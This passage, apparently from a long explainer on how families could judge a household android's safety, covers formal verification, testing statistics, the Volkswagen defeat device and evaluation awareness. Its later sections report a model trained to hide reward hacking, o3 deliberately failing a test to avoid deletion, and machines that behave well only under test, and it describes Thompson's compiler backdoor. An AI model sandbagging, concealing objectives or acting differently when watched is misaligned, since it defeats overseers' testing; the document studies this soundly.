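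Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, translated the rules into a model, added a simulated house and a simulated occupant, and ran a model checker on the result. They checked four requirements:

1. If the occupant sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
2. If the occupant sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
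3. If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot hasn't yet asked whether they want to watch television, it eventually comes over and asks.
4. At five o'clock, it registers that the occupant's medicine is due.

All four requirements held on every path through the model, which had roughly 300,000 to 580,000 states, depending on the requirement. Each check took 10 to 18 seconds on a laptop.

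The simulated occupant was much simpler than a person. The day lasted from noon until nine in the evening, and each hour the occupant did one of five things or nothing. To make this more realistic, the researchers used sensor records of someone who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. They gave the occupant 26 possible activities, and in a further version let activities overlap, such as eating a meal and taking medicine at the table. The last version had more than four million states, and checking each requirement took about 14 minutes, but all four requirements still held.

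These proofs assume that every sensor is accurate, so the robot always records an empty tray as empty. They also treat a command such as "lower the tray" as a single step that always succeeds. The model left out the separate software that handled navigation and obstacle avoidance, so the robot could satisfy all four requirements and still run into the occupant on its way to the kitchen.

A second model of the same rules gave very different results. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues let the sensor readings change arbitrarily at any moment. They also included the priorities that decide which of the robot's behaviours goes first and whether one can interrupt another. In this model they could not prove any of the several requirements they had proved in an earlier workshop paper, *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*. For example, the robot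 might never reach the kitchen because the doorbell could now ring, which it never did in the earlier model, and answering it has a higher priority.

Dixon and colleagues checked seven properties, of which three held and four failed, as they had expected. They proved, for instance, that once the robot has begun its routine for an open fridge door, it will go to the living room and announce that the door is open, since nothing can interrupt that routine. The robot gives this announcement a higher priority than the medicine reminder, which other behaviours can interrupt. A family would want to know about this kind of design decision, and they could discover it much more easily by reading the rules than by watching the robot.

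The earlier proofs were correct about their model, but an engineer who relies on one still has to judge whether the model leaves out anything important.

People are the hardest part to model. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes proofs that hold only while the people around a robot behave as the model assumes. The paper notes that people grow less cautious around machines as they get used to them, so an assumption that is true in the first week may be false a few months later. It also calls verifying a complete human-robot system unrealistic. According to *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), most formal verification in robotics has dealt with the robot's internal workings. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) cover only robots that avoid contact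 with people, because they consider physical interaction complex and contentious. Even for those robots, they warn that formal methods can quickly become intractable. The family's claim is about contact with people, so this work largely doesn't cover it.

### What an auditor can do with a neural network

The engineer could probably check the android's no-go zones the way Webster and colleagues checked Care-O-bot's rules. But the android's walking and grasping come from a trained network, which has no rules to translate. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, but only properties with a mathematical definition, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the camera images that contain a toddler.

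Access to the weights is still useful for finding faults. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors needed more than the ability to send queries and read the answers, which was often all they had. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The family can only keep moving the doll and the lamp, but an auditor with the android's weights could calculate which changes to a picture of a toddler would do most to stop the network from registering a person.

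Casper and colleagues also noted that an auditor with access to a model's inner workings can retrain it slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns, or study its internal activity for signs of how it reaches an answer. They wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of the maker's own tests as well. Makers worry that this much access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on the maker's premises or through an interface that runs the calculations without releasing the weights.

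An experiment the following year supported their case. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the weights, since the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

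Later evidence is less favourable to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours and an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools. Tools that looked inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated many different queries and needed no access to the weights.

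An auditor can therefore use interpretability to get leads and confirm them by other means, but cannot yet certify a large network by examining it. If the auditor finds no problems, the network may have none, or the tools may have missed them. These studies examined language models, so their findings apply more to the part of the android that holds conversations than to the part that moves its arms.

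### Thompson's compiler

So far the engineer has assumed that the program on the desk is the one running in the android. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why even honest source code does not guarantee this. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson described how to hide a back door in that step:

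1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both alterations to the copy.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then delete the alterations from its source code.

The source code of both the password program and the compiler is now clean, so someone could read every line and find nothing. Yet every compiler built with the altered one inherits the back door and puts it into every password program it compiles. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect people from code written by someone they don't trust, and pointed out that the same trick could work at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the hardware.

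As a partial defence, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted and always turns the same source into the same instructions, the final output should match it bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection. But the comparison requires a copy of the instructions in use, and the family cannot extract those from a sealed android. They would need attestation to show that the android is running the program the engineer read.

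The android's networks have a similar gap between what people can read and what runs. The maker might publish its training code and data, but training the networks again would rarely produce the same weights, so Wheeler's comparison is hard to apply here. Whoever controls the training can also plant behaviour that is hard to detect, even for an inspector who has the weights. A family with every file the maker owns would still have to trust the people who trained the networks, built the compiler and loaded the program into the android.

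## How much testing a given level of confidence requires

The family has no practical way to prove that the android will never hurt anyone. But one of their two weaker claims allows one bruise in a thousand dishwasher loads, and the other allows one in 100,000 hours of work. For claims like these, they can ask how long the android has to work without hurting anyone before they should believe its failure rate is low enough.

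### The rule of three

Suppose each dishwasher load carries the same independent chance p that the android bruises someone. The chance that n loads in a row go well is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the android has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 loads without a bruise, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the risk is any lower. Its chance of getting through 3,000 loads is only 5%.

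Statisticians usually find the failure probability p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, and rule out any higher value with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for medical trials without an adverse event. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. With only ten trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

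After 300 clean loads, or about ten months, the family can put the upper limit at 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, they need 3,000 loads, which takes just over eight years at one a day. If the android bruises someone once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and they need about 4,700 loads with no second bruise.

The 95% describes how reliable the testing method is, though people often misread it as the probability that the android is safe enough. If 100 families each tested an android that bruises someone once in a thousand loads, about five of them would still see 3,000 loads without a bruise.

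### Rarer and worse injuries

The same rule works for hours. To support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the android needs about 300,000 hours without one.

The family will want a much lower limit for serious injuries than for bruises, say fewer than one in 10 million hours. Even that limit would allow a serious injury somewhere every two and a half days if a million homes each had an android working four hours a day. The table shows how long it takes to support each claim if the android does one load or works four hours a day.

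| Claim | Record needed, with no failures | One android | 1,000 androids |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one bruise in 1,000 loads | 3,000 loads | 8 years | 3 days |
| At most one bruise in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 205 years | 75 days |
| At most one serious injury in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 20,500 years | 20.5 years |

If the 1,000 androids ran continuously, they would reach 30 million hours in 3.4 years. A fleet of 10,000, the first-year capacity that 1X claims to have sold, would take about two years at four hours a day.

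A large fleet could support claims that no single household could test in a lifetime. But someone has to collect the fleet's records, and owners have to report every injury. If an owner doesn't report an injury, the hour in which it happened counts as injury-free.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

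Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, so the family's limit for serious injuries is at the edge of that range. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sets a stricter standard of about one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks, and says that AI components cannot currently meet it. He does not derive this figure. To support a claim that its robot met this standard, a maker would have to run 1,000 of them continuously for 34 years without a failure.

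Makers can repair each fault as they find it and try to predict how reliable the program will become, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that reliability improves more and more slowly. In a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure, the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take longer to reach and remove rarer problems. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

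Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The maker can also have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote on what the robot does. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. The maker could then test each version to a modest standard and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

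Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. A maker who can't assume independence has to measure the shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

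A short test can also make the assumption look sound when it isn't. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no shared failures. A team that took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would calculate a rate of three failures per 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

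Some regulators have responded by no longer requiring a numerical target. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets none for software errors, because no available method could give enough confidence that a program had met one. It describes good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

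### What a clean record predicts

The family may care less about the failure rate than about what will happen next year. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean record predicts for someone who knows nothing else about the machine. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An android that has worked for 1,000 hours without bruising anyone therefore has a 50% chance of working another 1,000 hours without doing so, and a 10% chance of working another 9,000. However long its record, the chance that it will go equally long again without bruising anyone is only 50%.

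These odds rest on an assumption that Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic. It treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible at the start, including absurdly high ones, so the odds may seem too pessimistic. But the same assumption leads to the rule of three, since it gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

Most buyers know something about a robot before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents this as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and then revises those probabilities in light of the results. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like earlier experience of a failures in b hours. The expected failure rate is a/b before the test and a/(b + t₀) after t₀ clean hours. The chance of another t hours without a failure is then

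((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

Suppose an earlier model with almost the same program gives the family evidence worth one failure in a million hours, so a is 1 and b is 1,000,000. Before they test their own android, the chance that it works for 10,000 hours without bruising anyone is 99.010%. After 1,000 clean hours at home, the chance for another 10,000 is 99.011%. Without the earlier evidence, that second figure would be 9%. Nearly all of the family's confidence comes from the earlier model, so it is justified only if the two models are alike.

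Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, an observer who has seen it run for only 1,000 hours without failure could believe it has that chance only if they already gave it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test.

The maker's history can also provide prior evidence. If a maker's five earlier robots all met their safety target, and the family knows nothing else about its methods, the chance that the sixth will meet it is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%. The formula assumes that the sixth robot resembles the other five, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

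*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against ignoring such evidence and starting from ignorance, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini ran into this problem, since the prior they first considered gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. The paper on priors also warns that deliberately cautious estimates can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Using the evidence is good advice for a maker with extensive records, but the family can follow it only by relying on records they may be unable to check.

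### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

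Companies have since built bigger fleets, and researchers can now judge some of the more common outcomes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. They counted only miles driven without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but the crash data came from reports that federal regulators require.

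Deaths are so rare that 56.7 million miles was still too short a distance to judge their rate. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths plausible, but a rare fault could cause only a few crashes and still make them deadly.

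Household androids are harder to compare with people than self-driving cars are. Police reports record many of the crashes that human drivers cause, but there is no similar record of how often people bruise each other during chores such as unloading a dishwasher. The family has to decide what rate of bruises it would accept from an android.

### How researchers test robots

Robotics researchers usually ask the easier question of whether one learned program, called a policy, succeeds at a task more often than another. Trials on a real robot are slow, so researchers often run only a few dozen.

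Small numbers of trials leave a lot of uncertainty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. The exact 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81% for 12 successes in 20 trials and 46% to 88% for 14, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Researchers can save time by stopping as soon as the answer is clear, but they can't recalculate an ordinary confidence interval after every trial and stop when they like the result, because each extra look raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. A sequential test corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies in 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other equally reliable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to more detailed measures, such as how much of a task the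 robot completed, which can separate two policies sooner than pass or fail.

None of this testing comes close to establishing the rates the family cares about. Fifty trials without a bruise support an upper limit of about 6% on the bruise rate, 60 times the limit in the dishwasher claim.

Simulation allows far more trials, but Chur and colleagues note that things like friction, sensor noise and the way materials deform are hard to simulate accurately. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether combining a few real trials with many simulated ones can give a valid confidence interval for real performance. One way to do this is to run the robot through the same scenes in both settings, measure how much the simulated results differ from the real ones, and use that difference to correct the average from the larger set of simulated trials.

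Checking the simulator against real trials works best for common outcomes such as dropping a plate. Suppose the simulator makes the android's grip slightly gentler than it really is, so that simulated toddlers never get hurt. A few dozen real trials would probably contain no injuries either, so they would not reveal the mistake.

Earlier trials can also affect later ones. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of seven simulated industrial tasks, nobody resets the scene between jobs, so each job starts with whatever the last one left behind. The paper warns that treating jobs from the same run as independent would understate the uncertainty. It recommends that researchers count whole runs instead or account for the connection between jobs. Similarly, if the android leaves a wet patch on the floor in the morning, it may slip during several later chores.

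### Searching for failures

In random trials, the robot mostly faces situations it handles easily. Testers can find faults faster by deliberately choosing situations where it is likely to fail.

In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) built a system in which a language model proposes test cases in words, a statistical model estimates where failures are likely, and each result helps choose the next test. They first tried it on three networks for recognising coloured digits. They had trained one without sevens, another without cyan digits, and the third without ten random combinations of digit and colour. The search worked better when the failures followed a pattern, as with the missing digit or colour, than when they were scattered at random.

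They then used it on AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. The search covered 1,440 combinations of weather, season, time of day, cloud and background, using partly artificial images. It found failures faster than a version that chose some of its tests at random. But a search that concentrates on patterns it has already found can miss failures that don't fit them.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores how badly each recorded run breaks a set of rules, which can involve time. In a racing game, for example, a car that left the track had to return within 60 time steps. The original policy followed this rule in 8% of 100 runs, and retraining it with a larger penalty for staying off the track raised the figure to 99%. For a small wheeled robot in simulation, retraining raised the share of runs in which it reached its goal on time from 18% to 54%.

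The racing result of one violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%, and the worst violation after retraining was as severe as the worst one before it. Sakano and colleagues say that their method doesn't address coverage or rare events, so a regulator can learn from it only about behaviour in the sampled runs. The family could also score near misses, such as how close the android's arm came to someone's head, but they couldn't retrain the android afterwards.

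The family can't estimate the android's failure rate from a search that finds no failures. The rule of three needs trials that represent ordinary use, but in a search the family picks unusual ones. Suppose they try 500 variations on a doll lying in the android's path, and it stops every time. The rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, but only for situations chosen in the same way. If the android's weakness is a child pulling on its arm from behind, 5,000 more trials with dolls wouldn't reveal it.

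The numbers are just as misleading when a search finds failures. Five failures in 50 carefully chosen tests don't mean that the android will fail in 10% of its chores. To calculate a failure rate, testers would need to know how often each situation comes up in the house and how likely their search was to select it. They would also need some tests of every situation that matters, including those where they expect no trouble.

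### When the numbers stop applying

Estimating a failure rate from trials with no failures always requires assuming that the program stays the same, that failures are independent and that the trials resemble later use. All three assumptions can easily be false in a household.

The program stays the same only until the maker's next update. A small repair may leave most of the android's behaviour unchanged but, as Littlewood and Strigini note, there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system. After an update, the family can rely on the old record only if they have some reason to think the update didn't affect what they tested.

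Independence is a particular problem for fleets, because every android has the same program and so the same faults. If 1,000 androids work day and night from April to early August without injuring anyone, they complete three million hours, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of one injury per million hours. But if the program has a fault that makes them move too fast when the clocks go back in autumn, all 1,000 could hurt somebody on the same night. Testing more androids over the same months would not have revealed the fault, because the test did not include a clock change.

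A fleet spread over many homes is much better at finding faults that depend on the layout of a kitchen or the behaviour of a pet. Even then, the family shouldn't count every load as separate evidence. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had the same problem with children who had each received several treatments. None had a harmful reaction, so the researchers could not estimate how strongly reactions in the same child would be correlated. They instead calculated the upper limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

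The upper limit on the failure rate can depend heavily on the assumed correlation between loads in the same home. Suppose 30 homes each record 100 dishwasher loads without a failure. If the loads are independent, there are 3,000 trials and the upper limit is 0.1%. If the correlation within each home is 0.5, the loads are equivalent to only about 59 independent trials and the limit rises to 5%. If the android always does the same thing in the same home, they are equivalent to 30 trials, one for each home, and the limit is 10%.

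Moving house can make the last assumption false even if the android doesn't change. Suppose it bruises someone in one of every 20 loads when a small child is in the kitchen, and never otherwise. A couple without children could record 3,000 loads without a bruise and correctly conclude that it is safe enough for them. If they then move in with relatives whose toddler is present for a tenth of the loads, the android will bruise someone about once in 200 loads, five times as often as the dishwasher claim allows. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

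A test can also differ from ordinary use because it is a test. If the android moves more carefully whenever somebody stands nearby with a camera, the family could record thousands of hours without incident and still learn little about how it behaves when they leave the room.

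## Machines that behave differently when tested

A machine shows test recognition when its behaviour depends on signs of a test, whether or not anyone intended this. An android that moves more carefully in front of a camera is one example. The machine doesn't have to understand what a test is. If inspectors always test cars with the air conditioning off, a car that pollutes more with it on will pass.

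### Design, accident and strategy

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues describe Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. General Motors did this to fix a stalling problem, but it pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. The official test missed the excess because inspectors left the air conditioning off. The company had to pay $11 million and recall the cars. Contag and colleagues treat the design as a deliberate way to check that the car was not being tested, though an engineer who was only trying to fix the stalling could have built the same car.

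A trained machine can easily learn to recognize test conditions by accident. Suppose the android's maker trained and tested its vision network mostly in bright, tidy rooms. The network may depend on the brightness without anyone having noticed. If so, the android will do well in tests but badly in a dim, cluttered kitchen.

A trained system might also behave well during tests as its own strategy for achieving a goal it acquired in training. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's language model o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The researchers had constructed the situation, so the experiment shows that a model can do this, but not how often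 one would.

Suppose the family tests four androids with a doll on the floor, and each stops 500 times out of 500. The first has a program that takes extra care whenever someone is filming. The second stops only for objects in good light, which is where the family always puts the doll. The third has learned to rush its chores and stops only when a collision might get it sent back to the shop. The fourth stops for any object, anywhere. Their test records are identical, so the family can't tell from them which android it owns.

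The family would respond differently to each cause if they knew it. They could deal with the lighting problem by leaving the lights on. If the maker had planned the deception, they would have reason to doubt everything else it had told them. A strategy of the android's own would be the hardest to deal with, because an android that adapts to one kind of test may adapt to the next.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

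Volkswagen's cars are the best-documented case of machines recognizing a test. American regulators measured a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn. The driver followed a fixed speed profile called FTP-75, which imitates a stop-and-go city journey of 11.04 miles, takes about 31 minutes and averages 21.2 miles per hour. The rules also fixed conditions such as laboratory temperature. Regulators published all of this so that anyone could repeat a test and get a comparable result, but this meant manufacturers also knew exactly what a test would look like.

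The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States. According to the timeline in Thiruvengadam (2019), the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly. The award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over five routes in California, covering highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official test in a California state laboratory. The table compares their emissions of nitrogen oxides with the legal limit.

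| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills |

The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations. They had scanned all three cars for fault codes and found none. The engines were also already warm for the road tests, which should have lowered emissions, since diesel cars usually emit more just after a cold start. Car B did stay within the limit on some flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so a tester who had tried only those would have found nothing wrong.

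Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, and their measurements couldn't show why the emissions were so high. Car C's result on hills shows that a car can exceed a limit outside the laboratory without software that recognises tests. The university later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015, nearly sixteen months after the university submitted its report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device". The federal regulator issued its notice of violation two weeks later.

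Contag and colleagues then examined the software and found that the engine computer compared each drive with known test cycles and reduced some emission controls once the drive no longer matched any of them. They wrote a program to look for this mechanism and ran it successfully on 924 versions of the software. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, covering eight years and more than a dozen models, and at least one active test profile in 333. The average analysis took less than two minutes. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on by setting its parameters. A version from December 2014 contained an additional check, even though California was already investigating.

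The researchers could not have learned any of this by driving the cars; they had to inspect the software to find the cause of the discrepancy. But they knew what to look for only because road tests had revealed the discrepancy and led to an investigation and a confession. Their program recognised devices built like Volkswagen's but had limited ability to find other kinds, such as the timer-based one they discovered by hand in the Fiat 500X.

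Outside testing can sometimes also support a strong suspicion about the cause. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips. In a later review of European tests, ICCT worked out how much an engine should emit without a defeat device in its software, and set a threshold above which a defeat device was likely. Between 77% and 100% of tests and vehicle averages were above that threshold. The European Union began to phase in road tests for new cars in 2017.

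The family has a harder task than the people who tested the cars. The two Volkswagens exceeded the legal limit on all five routes, and a portable instrument could measure by how much. An android that bruises someone once in a hundred loads would show nothing unusual on most days, and no engineer can tell the family how often an honestly built android would bruise someone.

### What passing a test can identify

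Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a clean test record proves about a machine that may recognise tests. He writes about language models, but the argument also covers robots. It uses four definitions:

- An evaluation regime is a finite test procedure. It determines which histories, or sequences of inputs and responses, the tester can observe.
- A hypothesis is a complete account of how the machine would behave in every possible history, including those that no tester will ever see.
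- A machine is "evaluation-aware" if its behaviour depends on a signal that is statistically related to the test. The signal need not be reliable, and the machine need not represent it as a sign of a test.
- Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under a regime if they give every possible set of test results the same probability.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of histories.
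2. The machine's behaviour may depend on the signal.
3. Some pair of different hypotheses leads to identical behaviour in every history the tester can observe, and to different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within the regime can therefore determine which hypothesis of the pair is true. The probability of any test record depends on the tester's inputs, the signals that reach the machine and the machine's responses. If these are the same under both hypotheses, each record has the same probability under both, so any rule for turning records into verdicts will approve both machines equally often. More tests of the same kind don't help, whereas each new sequence tried on a combination lock eliminates one possibility. Unlike Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem about verifiers, this result doesn't require the machine to learn the tester's verdict.

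The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, so the theorem matters only to the extent that the assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the assumption would fail for machines too simple to respond to context. For more capable machines, one might object that training favours simple solutions and so would rarely produce two modes of behaviour. He answers by training a small language model to respond one way when its instructions announce an evaluation and another way when they don't. This shows that such machines can exist, but not how often training produces one when nobody wants it.

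In his simulated example, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid and must avoid squares of lava. In the test layouts, the bridge over the lava always has blue guardrails, but in later use only half the layouts have them. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In later use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.381%.

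Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the behaviour can be, which depends on how much the surroundings reveal. If test situations and ordinary ones are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference, across all behaviours, between the probability of a behaviour under test and its probability in ordinary use. I is the mutual information between the situation (test or ordinary use) and what the machine observes. I is zero if tests look exactly like ordinary use, and about 0.69 if they are always recognisable. In theory, a tester can therefore limit V by making tests realistic.

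The limit is too loose to help with rare injuries. To guarantee that the android bruises people at most 0.1 percentage points more often in ordinary use than under test, the family would need the value of I to be no higher than 0.0000005, and they would have no way of measuring whether it was. When tests are always recognisable, the formula allows V to be greater than one, so it sets no limit.

Santos-Grueiro argues that a good test record supports a conclusion about a machine's behaviour under the tested conditions, and that extending the conclusion to all conditions needs further justification. He accepts that testing still finds failures and measures performance under the tested conditions, and he doesn't claim that a machine that behaves well is deceiving anyone. He thinks evidence from inside the machine could provide the further justification in some cases, but doesn't claim that current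 methods can do so reliably.

### How recognition weakens a clean record

Most machines would not recognise every test. Suppose the android recognises each test with probability r and then behaves perfectly. When it doesn't recognise a test, it misbehaves at the rate q, as it would in ordinary use. Each trial reveals the problem with probability (1 − r)q, and n independent trials all miss it with probability

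(1 − (1 − r)q)^n.

If r is 0.99 and q is 0.01, each trial has one chance in 10,000 of revealing the problem. Even after 10,000 trials, the family would have a 37% chance of having missed it. In ordinary use, the android would bruise someone once in a hundred loads, ten times as often as the dishwasher claim allows.

The table shows how many trials the family needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bruise when q is 0.01.

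| Share of tests recognised | Trials needed | Time at one load a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 300 | 10 months |
| 90% | About 3,000 | 8 years |
| 99% | About 30,000 | 82 years |
| 99.9% | About 300,000 | 820 years |
| All | No number is enough | – |

The family can't tell which row applies, because they can't work out r from the tests. An android that recognises 99% of tests and bruises someone in 1% of ordinary loads produces the same test results, on average, as one that recognises no tests and bruises someone in 0.01% of loads, but only the second satisfies the dishwasher claim. Testing can estimate the product (1 − r)q, but not r and q separately. After 3,000 test loads without a bruise, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the product. If r is 0.99, the upper limit on q is 10%.

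These figures also assume that the android's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others, which is often too optimistic. The family might film every trial with the same tripod. If the android can recognise a test by the tripod, it can recognise all 10,000. If there is a 99% chance that the android behaves well whenever it sees the tripod, there is at least a 99% chance that it passes the whole series, and another million trials with the tripod would not bring that chance below 99%.

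### How often AI models recognise tests

Researchers have measured test recognition, which they call evaluation awareness, mostly in language models. They look for it in what a model writes and in its internal activity. By the end of 2025, at least four groups had observed it in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of evidence in six open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator, and used the average difference to score how test-like new prompts were. At each model's best layer, a test prompt scored higher than a real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

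The models' answers revealed far less. Another language model read 3,000 answers from each and looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested. Depending on the model tested, it found no signs in 93.9% to 99.8% of the answers and clear signs in at most 0.2%. The internal score also predicted poorly which answers would contain a sign. A tester who sees only the answers therefore can't conclude that a model treats the test like any other conversation just because its answers show no signs of awareness.

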